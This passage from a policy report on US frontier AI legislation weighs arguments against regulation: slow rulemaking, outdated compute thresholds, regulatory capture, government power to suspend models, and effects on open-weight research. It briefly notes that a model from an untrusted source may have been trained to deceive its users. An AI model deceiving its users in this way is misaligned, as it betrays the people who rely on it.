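| Compulsory security standard | Not at all | A lot, except against the best state hackers | Not at all |
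| Government purchasing | A little | Moderately | Not at all |
| Customer checks at cloud providers | Not at all | A little at today's threshold | A little at today's threshold |
| Chip export controls | Not at all | A little | Moderately, by delaying new models |
| Downstream defences | A lot for computer attacks, less in biology | The same | The same |

### The case against regulation

#### Slow rules

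AI changes faster than legislation. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the Frontier Act passed, officials would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, about twice as long as Moonshot took to get from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro.

The bill's threshold may also become outdated. The under secretary could raise the figure of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If better techniques keep halving the computing a model needs about every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years. It would then fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

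One response is to regulate less until people know more. *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) is a draft statute that would combine transparency duties with ordinary lawsuits and a three-year "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary state laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected to another proposal for a three-year limit on state laws, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). States can often act sooner than Congress, but companies then have to follow several sets of rules.

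#### Capture

Large companies may welcome rules that their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. The Frontier Act partly avoids this by reserving its expensive duties for developers that have spent at least $1 billion. A more serious worry is that each of the largest developers would hire its own verifier and might drop one that was too strict. The bill orders a yearly government report on the verifiers' independence, which would reveal such a problem but not prevent it.

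Companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying effort that removed an earlier chip measure from the defence bill. After months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. The tech industry's main estimate of what the federal government would save by overriding state AI laws, $600 billion through 2035, comes from a trade group and rests on the group's own assumptions. The risk of regulatory capture is a good reason to prefer simple rules that outsiders can check, but not to leave the decisions to the same companies.

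#### Concentrated power

A government with the power to shut down dangerous models could also use it, or threaten to use it, against models that embarrass the government. The executive branch already has some of this power. An export-control letter made Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5, and Surnow complains that officials never clearly explained their reasons or criteria for it.

The Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day. But a final order would require written findings and would expire after 90 days unless renewed on fresh findings, and the developer could challenge it in court. The act would also be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds. That might leave the government with less arbitrary power than it has now, when it can act through an unexplained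 letter.

#### Open research

The threshold of 10^26 operations would exempt nearly everything that universities train. The rule would still affect academic researchers indirectly, because many study open-weight models from large companies. If a company's verifier had to be satisfied that a model's benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, the company might decide that keeping the weights private was safer. Researchers would then lose a model they could examine freely, and hospitals would lose one they could run on their own computers.

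Rescorla thinks it is critical for trusted developers to offer open-weight models as well as hosted ones, because a model from an untrusted source may have been trained to deceive its users. If American and European companies stopped releasing weights, many honest users would switch to Chinese models, and attackers would lose very little. A rule that restricts only models with proven dangerous abilities would avoid most of this damage, but it would not bind Moonshot or DeepSeek unless China agreed to a similar rule.
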